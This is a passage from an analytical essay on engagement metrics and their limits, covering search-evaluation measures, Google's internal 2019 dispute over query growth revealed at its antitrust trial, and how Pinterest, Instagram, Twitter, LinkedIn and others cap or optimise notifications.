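| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Raising the second result's chance of satisfying the user from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.24 to the score if the first result is poor but only 0.06 if it is good, because most people would already have stopped. The score can never exceed 1. If the first result is certain to satisfy the user, the results below it don't affect the score. This is a drawback when people want a second source even after finding a good one.

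ERR has no place for good abandonment, because it scores only the pages behind the links. Arkhipova and Grauer, in *Evaluating Mobile Web Search Performance by Taking Good Abandonment into Account*, developed an alternative at the Russian search company Yandex. In their model, a snippet satisfies the reader with probability a. Otherwise, the reader clicks with probability c, and the page satisfies them with probability s. The chance of success at a result the user has reached is:

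a + (1 − a)cs

A searcher who is still unsatisfied may continue to the next result or give up. Arkhipova and Grauer assume that 90% continue after reading only the snippet and 80% after visiting a disappointing page. Adding up the chances of success at each result gives a measure called Psat.

Suppose a page has two results, each with c = 0.5 and s = 0.8, and neither snippet contains an answer. The first result satisfies 40% of users and 53% go on to the second, where 40% of those succeed. The total is 0.61. Now suppose the search engine puts an answer in the first snippet that satisfies 60% of readers:

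| Measure | No answer in snippets | Answer in first snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ERR | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Psat | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Of the three metrics, only Psat shows the benefit. A company that counted clicks would reject the improvement, and one that used ERR would see no difference.

Arkhipova and Grauer tested Psat by making real results pages worse. When they replaced every snippet with a mediocre one, Psat detected the damage in 99% of samples of 1,000 pages. ERR never detected it, because its formula ignores snippets. Swapping the second and fourth results was a fairer comparison, and the detection rates were similar, at 98% for Psat and 97% for ERR. The probabilities in Psat came from only ten student volunteers, so other users' habits could give different values.

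### Quick wrong answers

Arkhipova and Grauer's assessors judged whether each snippet contained a correct answer, but measures of behaviour include no such check. A person who reads a false answer, believes it and leaves after five seconds looks the same in the logs as a person who reads a true one. Self-reports have the same problem. Williams and colleagues had participants report whether they had completed each task, but someone who trusts a wrong answer will say yes.

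AI-written answers make this more important, because a user can take the answer from the results page without opening any source. The studies described here tested links, snippets and short answer boxes, so applying their measures to AI answers is an extrapolation. Some of the signals seem likely to mislead. More time on screen was a weak sign of satisfaction with short answer boxes, but a padded AI answer also takes longer to read. Rephrasing a query usually suggests that the first results were poor, while a follow-up question to an AI system may mean the first answer was useful.

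A simple calculation shows how much a fast wrong answer can distort a comparison. Suppose ordinary results take 60 seconds and leave 5% of people with a wrong answer, while an AI answer takes 15 seconds and leaves 20% with one. Time to success strongly favours the AI answer if everyone believes what they read. If each wrong answer later costs the user w seconds, the total expected cost is:

ordinary results: 60 + 0.05w

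AI answer: 15 + 0.20w

The AI answer is better only if w, the time lost to a wrong answer, is below 300 seconds. A wrong release year for a film may lose the user no time. A wrong departure time could easily make the user miss a train and lose an hour, and the expected time lost would then be 240 seconds with ordinary results and 735 seconds with the AI answer.

*Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* (2013) argued for combining live experiments with expert ratings, because each misses something. Experts could not tell whether one searcher wanted the state of Florida or the rapper Flo Rida, and only that person's behaviour could settle it. Live experiments have trouble detecting subtle faults when people still find something they can use. Experts are also better at catching factual errors that users don't notice. A company could check a random sample of 400 answers, which is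 enough to estimate an error rate of 20% to within about 4 percentage points. It could then count wrong answers as failures, however quickly the user left.

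## Search companies' live experiments and internal records

A good measure of success makes no difference unless a company uses it to decide what to launch. In 2012, Bing's top executives had two main long-term goals: a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. Many projects had incentives to increase them. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a broken product did very well on similar measures.

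### A bug that raised queries and revenue

A bug in a Bing experiment gave one group of users very poor search results. Their queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing counted consecutive repeats of the same query within half an hour only once, so the rise in queries did not come simply from people pressing the search button again.

People searched again and also clicked more advertisements, which looked more relevant beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and brings in more revenue at first, but loses customers over time.

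Monthly queries equal the number of users multiplied by sessions per user and queries per session, so a rise in queries per session can hide a fall in visits. Suppose each user makes 20 queries a month, over 10 sessions of 2 queries each. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.2, Bing could lose 9% of its visits and still report as many queries as before. If revenue per session rises by 30%, it could lose 23% of its visits before revenue per user fell below its old level. The extra queries also appear immediately, while people may take months to change search engine.

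Kohavi and colleagues want fewer queries per session, as long as people finish their tasks, and more sessions per user. The first goal is bounded because every session starts with a query, so queries per session can't fall below one. The second goal is unbounded. Bing made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion. Revenue remained a goal, but Kohavi and colleagues wanted to raise it without reducing measures such as sessions per user.

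They also assume that a better product will eventually attract more users, which an experiment with groups of fixed size cannot test. Counting queries can also mislead a company when it buys advertising for its search engine. It may bid most for the advertisements that lead to sessions with the most queries, even though people may have struggled in those sessions.

### Testing sessions per user at Yandex

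In *Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction*, Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues compared sessions per user with other measures in eight live experiments at Yandex. Experts had judged in advance whether each change would help or harm users. Some changes were deliberately harmful, such as restoring a year-old ranking algorithm.

| Measure | Agreed with experts | Contradicted experts | No significant result |
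|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Time to first click | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Abandonment rate | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Predicted switching | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Sessions per user never led to a wrong conclusion, but it was usually inconclusive. It did not detect the return of the old algorithm. A company that relied on it alone would miss a lot of damage, and running experiments for longer may not solve this. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key measures, the margin of error on a percentage change did not shrink as an experiment went on.

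The Yandex team's own measure, predicted switching, estimates the chance that a session contains a move to another search engine, using patterns from people whose switches Yandex could observe. It is bounded because the best possible score is zero. But switching is not always a sign of failure. Earlier research that the team cites attributes 57% of switches to poor results and 26% to people wanting to check or add to what they had found.

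The team also tried a version that distinguished clicks on advertisements and on special results, such as images, from ordinary clicks. By this measure, an improvement to the special results appeared harmful. The page design affects how many such results there are to click, so the measure reflected a change in the page rather than a change in satisfaction. Eight experiments are too few to rank the measures with much confidence, especially since the team was testing its own proposal.

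### Google's dispute over query growth

Google faced the conflict between efficient searches and query growth in early 2019. Its emails became public in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against the company. On 1 February, finance staff asked search managers for slightly higher targets for daily desktop users in the United States and Germany, to match the assumptions behind sales quotas. Four days later, Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, announced a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, in *Search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019). He listed slow query growth as the first cause of weak revenue, along with late launches of changes meant to raise revenue and weak spending by some advertisers.

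Search managers discussed the pressure in *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019), an email thread between Benedict Gomes, then head of Google Search, and his colleagues. Shashi Thakur, who led much of the engineering, compared search to a shopping mall. A store stood for a "journey" (a user's pursuit of one aim), looking at a product stood for a query, and a purchase stood for a click on an advertisement. His team wanted people to return to the mall often and visit a variety of stores, but also wanted each store visit to be efficient, which could mean looking at fewer products.

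Thakur concluded that the team could not finely optimise for queries unless it abandoned its work on efficient journeys. He expected efficiency to bring people back later with more things to look up. This is close to Bing's rule, and the team planned to adopt a measure of journeys per daily user. He also objected to a precise target for the number of daily users. That measure counts each person once a day however much they search, but he thought the team could fine-tune it only by "hacking" engagement.

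Nick Fox, the head of product for Search, was more open to the advertising team's complaint. He compared Google to a factory in which advertising staff controlled the price of each item and search staff controlled the quantity. He still thought the search team's approach was right, but he saw no reason to avoid reasonable changes that increased queries and looked good on other measures. In his view, drops in queries need not count against the target if they came from helping users search more efficiently. Thakur replied that changes to increase queries and changes to improve efficiency affected the same product and users, so they would work against each other.

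Thakur had the better argument if the target was total queries. Fox's version would credit the team with each increase separately, as the advertising team did with revenue. But counting only increases keeps the original bias, because staff get no reward for removing an unnecessary query.

Google had planned a company goal of 2% growth in commercial queries for 2019. It removed query growth from the published goal because a colleague feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations, not out of concern for users. Thakur still wanted an internal goal that included query growth. Google's slides for an initiative called Project Mercury set a 2019 goal of increasing commercial visits and linked more queries and new advertising formats to a larger revenue opportunity.

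Gomes wrote that search was "getting too close to the money". He still thought it was good to aspire to more queries and more users. He was willing to have his team investigate lost queries but not help with lost revenue. When a government lawyer questioned him in 2023 about the thread, he said that the advertising team also wanted to keep users for the long run, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023).

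The code yellow ended after seven weeks. Prabhakar Raghavan, then in charge of advertising, credited "heroic RPM engineering", meaning work to increase revenue per thousand searches. Queries remained weak, and he told Gomes that the full-year plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". The advertising team had therefore met its short-term target mainly by earning more from each search.

Gomes drafted an annoyed reply, which he did not believe he had sent. He wrote that it would be easy to increase the number of queries for a while in ways that were bad for users, and that they should discuss it if the company wanted to do so. In court he gave turning off spelling correction as an example and said Google would never do it.

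Gomes's more important argument in the draft was that using queries to decide which changes to launch would have "a subtly bad effect" even if nobody chose to do the obviously bad things. The Bing bug shows how this could happen. If a team tests hundreds of changes and keeps those that increase queries, it will tend to keep some that make answers harder to find, and each of these can look like an ordinary success.

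### Requests to raise queries through Chrome

In a later exchange that critics have emphasised, *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), Dischler asked colleagues to reconsider a "rollback" of a change to the address bar of Google's Chrome browser and to find quick changes that would increase queries. The emails do not show that Google reversed any change to its web ranking, although the newsletter Where's Your Ed At argued in *In Response To Google* that it had. Google told the writer he was wrong.

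Anil Sabharwal, who led the Chrome team, had offered other ways to recover queries. By 3 May 2019, the exchange had reached this point:

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Two new kinds of search suggestion in the address bar | Ready to launch |
| More search suggestions, placed higher in the address bar's list | Experiments about to start |
| Undoing the address-bar change from seven months earlier | Decision postponed, then Dischler asked for it again |
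| More space around the search box on the new-tab page | Dischler asked about it |
| Other quick ranking changes | Dischler asked about them |

The emails do not show what happened to the last three. "Ranking" in the last row may not have meant the ranking of web results, because Sabharwal had used the word for the order of suggestions in the address bar.

Sabharwal wrote that everyone agreed undoing the earlier change would harm users, and that some people in a test of the rollback had reported it as a bug. Dischler argued that missing the revenue plan again would hurt the share price and the sales team. He also said he had not pressed harder because he did not want to damage any team's culture.

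The best evidence of query growth affecting users is a remark by Sabharwal about the original change. He wrote that if his team had known its effect on queries, they would probably not have launched it until other launches could offset the loss. Everyone on the team considered the change better for users. Under that policy, Chrome would have delayed an improvement because it reduced searches, even though nobody had deliberately made the product worse.

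When some of the 2019 emails came out at the trial, a Google spokesperson responded to criticism based on Gomes's emails by telling Gizmodo that the company's advertising systems do not affect organic (unpaid) results (*New Google Trial Docs May Explain Why Search Sucks So Bad Now*). Even if true, the statement covers only the ranking score. Revenue targets could still influence which browser features Google launches, and they clearly influenced the discussion in the Chrome emails.

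### Counting needs instead of queries

Gomes and Raghavan eventually agreed on another measure, the semantic user need (SUN). Google groups queries with similar meanings from a single visit and counts the group once. The first three examples below are like those the government's lawyer used during Gomes's court testimony. The fourth shows a limitation.

| What the user does in one visit | Queries | SUNs |
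|---|---|---|
| Searches for "costume", then "Halloween costume" | 2 | 1 |
| Searches only for "Halloween costume" and finds one | 1 | 1 |
| Searches for "Halloween costume", then "D.C. restaurant" | 2 | 2 |
| Searches for "Halloween costume", finds nothing and leaves | 1 | 1 |

A single need counts as at most one SUN, so making someone rephrase a query no longer raises the score. If the grouping works, the rephrased queries in an experiment like Bing's would not look like growth. Gomes said the measure should go up when Google serves a wider variety of needs, even if queries go down.

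But a SUN counts a need that someone brings to Google, whether or not Google meets it, so the second and fourth rows get the same score. Like sessions, SUNs can count one need twice if the user comes back later to finish. The total has no upper limit, so a page could raise it by prompting people to search for things they had not been looking for. Google would need a separate measure of success to exclude these cases. Gomes rejected the lawyer's description of SUNs as a measure of user experience, saying that they measured how useful Google was for serving a variety of needs.

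The change may cost Google less than the 2019 dispute suggests. The government's lawyer, who had a company presentation on the subject, asked Gomes whether SUNs with only one or two queries accounted for 78% of Google's revenue, and Gomes did not know. If the figure is right, most of the revenue comes from searches that are already short, so removing unnecessary queries from long ones would put much less revenue at risk.

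### What Google measures for AI answers

Google still used SUNs in 2024 to judge AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. In a July update for its board, Google (2024) reported that AI Overviews had increased SUNs by 1.4% within the affected slice of US English searches and by 0.18% across all US searches. If the whole increase came from that slice, the slice made up about 13% of US SUNs. Google also reported that the average delay had fallen from 1,628 to 1,370 milliseconds and that the rate of meaningful or severe factual errors was lower, but the error rate itself is not public.

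These measures make up for some of the weaknesses of SUNs, since a fast, accurate answer is more likely to meet a need. The update still presents growth in SUNs as engagement. An error rate also measures only correctness, and a correct answer may not be what the user was looking for.

Google's *Are LLMs impacting Search usage?* (2024) also examined whether the Gemini app was reducing searches. Several teams compared search use among people who adopted the app, measured by queries, SUNs and visits, and found no statistically significant effect on overall mobile search use. This result is relevant to Google's business, but stable use does not show whether people benefited. If Gemini met their needs more efficiently, they might use Search less without being worse off.

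Google has continued to publicly cite query growth as evidence of success. MediaPost's *Google Hits Back At Pew Report* describes data released with Google's second-quarter 2025 results as suggesting that AI Overviews drive over 10% more queries. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that people search more as they learn that Search can meet more of their needs, Search Engine Journal reported. In August 2025, Liz Reid, the head of Search, said in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that people were happier with the experience and searching more than ever. After the first quarter of 2026, Pichai credited AI features with bringing queries to an "all-time high", according to Search Engine Journal (2026).

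Pichai's explanation is plausible, because people can now ask questions that a list of links handled badly. But a rise in total queries could come from new needs or from repeated attempts at old ones. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* made this objection in 2024, asking whether a feature meant to provide answers faster should lead people to search more. Google could partly answer it by publishing queries and SUNs for the same searches. If queries rose by 10% and SUNs by 9%, nearly all of the growth would come from additional needs. If SUNs rose by only 1%, people would be making about 9% more queries for each need. Some of the extra queries might be useful follow-ups, so Google would also have to report how often people succeeded.

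Much less is public about Microsoft. The U.S. Department of Justice's 2025 exhibit list for the remedies hearing in the Google case includes internal documents from Google, OpenAI, Apple and Mozilla, but none from Microsoft. Bing's published work on success and utility predates AI-written answers, so it does not show whether Microsoft now judges those answers the same way.

### Clicks as a ranking signal

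Google also uses people's behaviour to decide which results to show. In notes published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim lists three fundamental signals of whether a page is relevant to a query: links from other pages, the words on the page, and how long users have stayed on the page before returning to the search results. The notes mention NavBoost, a system Kim spent years developing, in connection with the third signal.

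Another system, Glue, covers the whole results page. Trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) quote Edward Fox, Google's expert witness, explaining that Glue combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes into a common measure. This lets Google compare an ordinary link with a feature such as a block of images. Google can also use some information about people who find an answer without clicking.

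Some Google staff worried about relying on such measures. In internal slides, Google (2023) describes testing click predictions on about a billion new examples of user behaviour a day. It calls this objective fully quantifiable, unlike search quality as a whole, and leaves most of the balancing of different measures to later stages. In an internal email from Google (2023), an employee suggests that a single signal could outperform the whole ranking system on a given measure, with NavBoost's effect on clicks as a likely example, and asks how to avoid relying too much on metrics. A ranking system can therefore score very well on clicks without being the best one for users.

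A website's owner could exploit these signals by paying people, or programming software, to search for a phrase, click on the site and stay there. The trial exhibits give no figures for how often this happens or how well it works, but they do show that outsiders manipulate other signals. Kim recalled that around the time he started a team to assess the quality of pages, "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to produce thousands of articles on each topic. In an appeal filing quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*, Google says that spammers buy or hack legitimate websites and replace their content, and argues that fighting spam depends on keeping its methods secret. Google was resisting orders to share data with rivals, so it had an interest in stressing the danger.

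The shape of the signal affects how someone would fake it. Kim said that engineers pass almost every signal outside Google's main language-model systems through a sigmoid or a similar curve and choose the threshold. If Google treats time on a page this way, a very long stay adds little more than a fairly long one. Suppose a stay of t seconds scores σ((t − 30)/5), where σ is the sigmoid. One fake visitor who stays for 6,000 seconds scores about 1, while 100 fake visitors who each stay for 60 seconds score almost 100 in total. Adding up raw seconds would give 6,000 in both cases. The curve removes the benefit of keeping one visitor on the page for hours, but someone who can fake many visitors loses almost nothing, so Google would still have to detect which visitors are fake.

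## Field experiments on feeds, recommendations and notifications

People who open a feed often have no question in mind, so a company can't easily tell when they have had enough. Notifications are easier to limit because the company decides how many to send. Several companies have tested limits with real users and published at least some of the results.

### How a notification budget works

Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, at first limited its emails with waiting periods. Zhao, a Pinterest engineer, explained in the talk *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest* that software predicted how likely each user was to click on each type of email. It then set how many days the user had to wait before getting another email of that type, with shorter waits for people who clicked more.

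Pinterest had no limit on the total number of emails it sent, so people received more whenever a team introduced a new type. If more users then visited the site, Pinterest couldn't tell whether the cause was better emails or just more of them.

Its replacement gives each user a weekly budget of recommendation messages. With a budget of three, the software might send the best message available on Monday, Thursday and Saturday. A new type of email now has to displace an existing one, so a team can no longer improve its results by sending more. The budget sensibly excludes legal notices and messages from friends, but a team could still get around it by having its recommendations classified as something else.

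Pinterest then had to decide how large each budget should be. Its simplest formula was:

value of a notification = (1 − chance the user visits anyway) × chance the user clicks

With some made-up probabilities, it gives these values:

| User | Chance of visiting anyway | Chance of clicking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very active | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Casual | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Almost inactive | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

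On Pinterest's data, the formula gave the highest values to people who had used the site on roughly 4 to 15 of the past 28 days.

The formula treats every message in a week as equally useful, although a second reminder usually achieves less than the first. It also undervalues notifications to very active users, because it assumes their other visits are unrelated to the notifications. Pinterest therefore trained a model to predict each user's activity for any number of messages. The value of a third message, for example, is the predicted activity with three messages minus the predicted activity with two.

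Suppose a casual user would visit on 2 days a week without notifications, 2.5 with one, 2.7 with two and 2.75 with three. The first notification adds 0.5 days, the second 0.2 and the third 0.05. Suppose also that a very active user's first notification adds 0.1 days and the second 0.03. If Pinterest has three notifications to divide between them, it sends two to the casual user and one to the active user.

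In the experiment, Pinterest sent one group of users 5% fewer push notifications (alerts on a phone) than it sent the control group, and the click rate on them rose by 17%. The click rate on emails rose by 20%, and about 2% more people used the site each day. The click rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they can rise without any extra clicks. If 100 messages get 10 clicks and the company drops 20 that nobody would have clicked, the click rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. The increase in daily users is a real gain for Pinterest, though it doesn't show whether those people were glad to be reminded.

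### Counting each person once a day

Pinterest's system was bounded by its objective as well as its budget. The company mainly wanted more daily active users, and a notification to someone who would have opened the app anyway doesn't raise that count. If Pinterest had maximised clicks instead, its most active users would have been the best targets, because they click the most.

Instagram switched from one approach to the other. Meta (2022), which owns Instagram, describes a daily notification listing friends' new "stories" (short-lived posts). The old system sent it to people who were likely to click. Many of them were active users who would have seen the stories without it. Meta ran an experiment that dropped each notification with 50% probability, and trained a model on the results to estimate:

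value = chance of being active if sent − chance of being active if not sent

Sending only the notifications with the highest values substantially reduced their number compared with the old system, with no decline in engagement. Meta gives no figures for either result, but this is good evidence that the choice of measure can matter more than the cap, as in the comparison between search systems A and B. Under a yes-or-no measure of daily activity, there was nothing to gain from notifying people who were coming anyway.

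For the same total number of messages, Pinterest's optimised system sent more to casual users and fewer to the most active ones. The new system may be worse for someone who is happy visiting twice a week.

Instagram's system also contains a quota that works less well as a bound. Meta first sent every notification whose estimated value exceeded a threshold, but the number sent fluctuated as the model's estimates shifted. It then switched to ranking notifications by estimated value and sending a fixed fraction from the top. If the fraction is 30%, the system sends the top 30% even on a day when hardly any are worth sending, whereas a threshold on the value itself would let the number fall to zero.

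### Budgets that serve an unbounded goal

A budget limits the number of messages, but a company can choose that number to maximise use. Twitter (now X) did this with its daily limit on push notifications. According to Twitter's *A hybrid approach to personalize notification volume*, everyone originally had the same limit. The company then predicted how each person would respond to different limits over two months and, for many users, chose the limit c with the highest score:

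U(c) = expected number of logins + α × chance that the user still accepts notifications

Here α is a weight that Twitter chooses. Suppose a limit of 2 leads to 30 logins and a 98% chance that the user keeps notifications on, while a limit of 5 leads to 31 logins and a 95% chance. Twitter picks 5 unless α is above about 33. Annoyance counts only if it leads people to log in less or turn notifications off. For people who rarely used the app, Twitter had too little data for individual predictions, so it tested limits on groups of similar users.

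Personal limits on notifications increased daily users by 0.62% on iPhones and 0.39% on Android phones, without significantly reducing the number of people who accepted notifications. Reddit similarly estimates a daily notification budget for each user, according to the software engineering newsletter ByteByteGo. Reddit increases the budget if another notification would add enough value, after allowing for the risk that the user turns notifications off.

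*Should I send this notification?* (2022) reports another experiment on Twitter users. Raising the daily limit on notifications without filtering out less useful ones produced small gains in daily users but a significantly lower open rate. Fewer people also seemed to stay reachable by notification, though this was not statistically significant. A team judged on daily users over a few weeks could easily have chosen the higher limit.

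Some systems also give repeated messages less credit. *TIM* (2024) describes notifications at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, where each user has a daily quota. The day is divided into slots. If p_k is the chance of a click in slot k and n_k is the number of notifications sent in it, the software maximises:

sum of p_k n_k − λ × sum of n_k²

The second sum is a penalty that makes each further notification in the same slot less valuable. If the quota is four notifications in total, the chance of a click is 10% in one slot and 6% in the other, and λ = 0.01, the best plan is to send three notifications in the first slot and one in the second. Without the penalty, all four would go in the first slot.

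Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes how Instagram lowers the score of a notification that resembles others in content, author or product type. Meta reports that this significantly reduced the number of notifications per day and increased the click rate.

A limit on notifications also needs to specify whether it applies to each user or to all users combined. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) describes a method that maximises visits subject to a minimum number of clicks and a maximum number of notifications across all users. A combined limit of one million notifications for a million users averages one each, but it allows the company to send ten each to 100,000 of them.

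An app company can usually raise its own limits on notifications when growth slows, but it can't change limits imposed by phone makers. *Large-Scale Notification Dispatch with Bundle Treatments and Multi-Outcome Uplift Optimization* lists manufacturers' per-user quotas among the constraints on apps such as short-video services. These quotas apply even if another message would increase use, though they don't indicate when a user has had enough.

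### LinkedIn's minimum number of messages

A LinkedIn design comes closer to a target that is met and then stops. Gupta and Liang (2020), in *Active user message diet*, a patent assigned to LinkedIn's owner Microsoft, describe software that solves this problem for each member:

send as few messages as possible, subject to expected activity reaching a target and expected complaints staying below a limit

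Unsubscribing or marking a message as spam counts as a complaint. Once a member's expected activity reaches the target, extra activity adds no value and each further message counts against the objective. This satisficing target also favours sending fewer messages, so it avoids the problem in the earlier examples, where every outcome above the threshold was equally good.

A patent doesn't prove that LinkedIn used the design, but *Email Volume Optimization at LinkedIn* (2016) reports live experiments on a system for controlling email volume. The company had already cut its emails by about half in 2015, and complaints fell by 65%, according to Digital Trends' *LinkedIn says it has a new plan for cutting email output*. That means complaints per email fell by about 30%. The Next Web (2015) reported that LinkedIn was also introducing daily and monthly limits.

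LinkedIn had just paid millions of dollars in damages in a related lawsuit, so it may not have made the cuts mainly to keep members. The company also chooses the activity target in the patent, and the target does little to restrain managers if they raise it every quarter.

### Effects that take months to appear

Limits on notifications can look harmful in a short experiment. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post, quotes Facebook data scientists on a test that sent people only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. Facebook use fell at first. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually return more, so it continued the experiment for a year. Use gradually recovered and ended up higher than with the usual number of notifications. The data scientists also reported higher satisfaction. The published extract doesn't include the sizes of these effects.

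Google's research on advertising explains how such reversals can occur. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people learn to ignore ads after seeing too many poor ones, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. In a normal experiment, the difference in clicks between the two groups combines the immediate effect of extra ads with any change in people's habits.

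To separate the immediate effect of the new ads from what people learned by seeing them over time, Google showed the experiment and control groups the same ads after the experiment ended. Any remaining difference had to come from learning. This took months, so Google added a comparison that worked during the experiment. Each day, it showed the new ads to a fresh random group for that day only, and compared that group with the one that had been seeing the new ads all along. Both saw the same ads that day, but the fresh group still had the habits of ordinary users, so the difference measured learning.

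People's willingness to click changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level. As an example with invented figures, suppose extra ads immediately raise revenue by 5% but eventually make people 8% less willing to click, and that a fraction 1 − e^(−t/60) of this decline has happened after t days. Revenue is still about 3% above normal after two weeks, so a two-week experiment would support adding the ads. But revenue falls below normal after 54 days and ends about 3% down.

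Google used the results to build a long-term overall evaluation criterion. In 2011 it changed its ad ranking to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business.

Google set this deployed limit by measuring the same kind of goal over a longer period. It based the limit on the point beyond which more ads would reduce long-term income, not on a judgement that users had seen enough, so the limit could still be higher than users would choose. The researchers also found the effects of changes to page design much harder to predict than those of changes to ad quality. Each study typically took about three months, so Google had few to learn from.

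### Caps inside the ranking formula

A more ambitious step would be to limit what counts as success in the feed itself, perhaps starting with watch time. A platform could score each video by the share that a viewer watched, up to a maximum of 1. Watching all of a 10-second clip would score 1, and watching 15 minutes of a 20-minute lecture would score 0.75. This stops a long video from winning just because it is long, but ten 10-second clips watched in full score 10 in under two minutes. Because the cap applies to each video, the platform gains by showing more videos, just as an optimiser with a cap on each session gained by opening more sessions.

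A platform could also cap the total for a session. Once a person reached the cap, further videos would add nothing, so the ranking software would have to choose among them on another basis or stop recommending. Cunningham and colleagues describe many changes to ranking at large platforms, but no session cap. Ranking formulas often contain hundreds of terms and companies publish few of them, so a platform could use a cap without outsiders knowing. The formula in X's public ranking code includes a term with no upper limit for the seconds a reader spends on a post.

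Platforms also limit signals for purposes other than bounding engagement. Some cap or rescale the effect of actions such as blocking or reporting, to stop organised groups from burying a post. Bing's $10 cap on revenue per user made experiments more precise. A cap meant to stop rewarding engagement beyond "enough" has the same formula but must be low enough to affect ordinary users. If a typical person spends 30 minutes a day on an app, a 30-minute cap removes the company's incentive to raise that to 40, whereas a 600-minute cap only limits a few extreme values in the average.

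In 2021, Facebook applied a stricter limit to political and civic posts by removing all the weight that its ranking gave to predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues had also changed their ranking for civic and health content. These changes depend on the topic rather than on how much somebody has already seen, so a person could scroll through political posts for as long as before.

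### Changing the signal instead

The main alternative to bounding an objective is to measure something closer to what people value. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. Watch time is as open-ended as clicks, so the gain came from the better measure rather than from a bound.

Many platforms now ask a small random sample of users questions such as whether a post was worth their time, then train software to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using surveys about individual posts. The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. They can still be useful when a feed chooses among thousands of posts, because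 small improvements in each choice add up.

In 2020, Facebook tested ranking political content using predictions of whether people would say a post was "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. In another Facebook analysis, adding signals such as clicks on the "X" that hides a post raised people's "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. People use such negative signals at only about 0.5% of the rate of positive reactions, but the signals appear to be informative.

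Wording affects the answers. When asked whether posts were "worth your time", people almost always answered 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so the question doesn't distinguish well between good and very good posts. YouTube therefore used a scale that ran from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The engagement ranking showed more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. The study also explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted, which reduced angry and partisan content but may have shown people more posts that agreed with their existing views.

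Removing the ranking altogether is a poor substitute for changing its objective. When Facebook and Instagram gave people semi-chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual ranking used quality scores as well as engagement predictions, so the experiments don't show that ranking by engagement alone improves quality.

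Surveys don't supply a bound either, because each answer has a maximum but the total grows with the number of posts rated. Six posts rated 5 add up to 30, while twelve posts rated 3 add up to 36. If managers judge the product by the total, a longer session of mediocre posts can therefore outscore a shorter session of better ones, though this doesn't matter when software only chooses which post to show next. Using the average rating would fix this, but a platform could raise its average by showing very few posts.

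It is also hard to tell whether better posts make people's lives better. Facebook made a major ranking change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction". Its 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had received the change and those who had gone without it for six months. Ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. It is therefore far easier for platforms to check whether a change improved people's opinions of particular posts than whether people spent the right amount of time.

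### Does retention discipline companies?

The experiments give some support to the argument that a company concerned about retention needs no bound. In three of them, a change that seemed good for users reduced activity at first and increased it later, or a change that seemed bad did the reverse:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Use fell | Use was higher after a year |
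| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality scores from its ranking | Views were up about 0.4% after one month | Activity was lower after two years |

A company that waited for long-term results would have made the better choice each time. But experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and those used for team goals run for 6 to 12 months. The Facebook result on quality scores is known only at one month and two years. If the effect on activity reversed after 18 months, even a team with a one-year goal would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

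The examples are also cases in which users' interests and long-term use turned out to agree, so they don't show what a company does when the two still conflict after a year. Companies have less reason to publish cases of conflict, and an experiment that measures only use can't detect them. Facebook's notification test is better than the others in this respect because the team also reported satisfaction.

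The Donut's *Social media is trying harder to get your attention* (2024), a newsletter item based on figures from the Wall Street Journal, reported that nearly every major social media app had increased its notifications since July 2023. Instagram users received 12 more notifications in January 2024 than in the previous July. The increase came after Facebook had described its year-long test and Instagram had worked on sending fewer daily digests. The data are second-hand, and some of the increase could come from new features or more activity among friends. Even so, the lesson that sending fewer notifications works better in the long run clearly did not settle how many to send, even within Meta.

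A fixed limit doesn't depend on a company's patience or on dissatisfied users leaving. But somebody has to choose the limit, and the experiments on notifications suggest that companies usually choose the one that maximises use.

### How producers and staff respond

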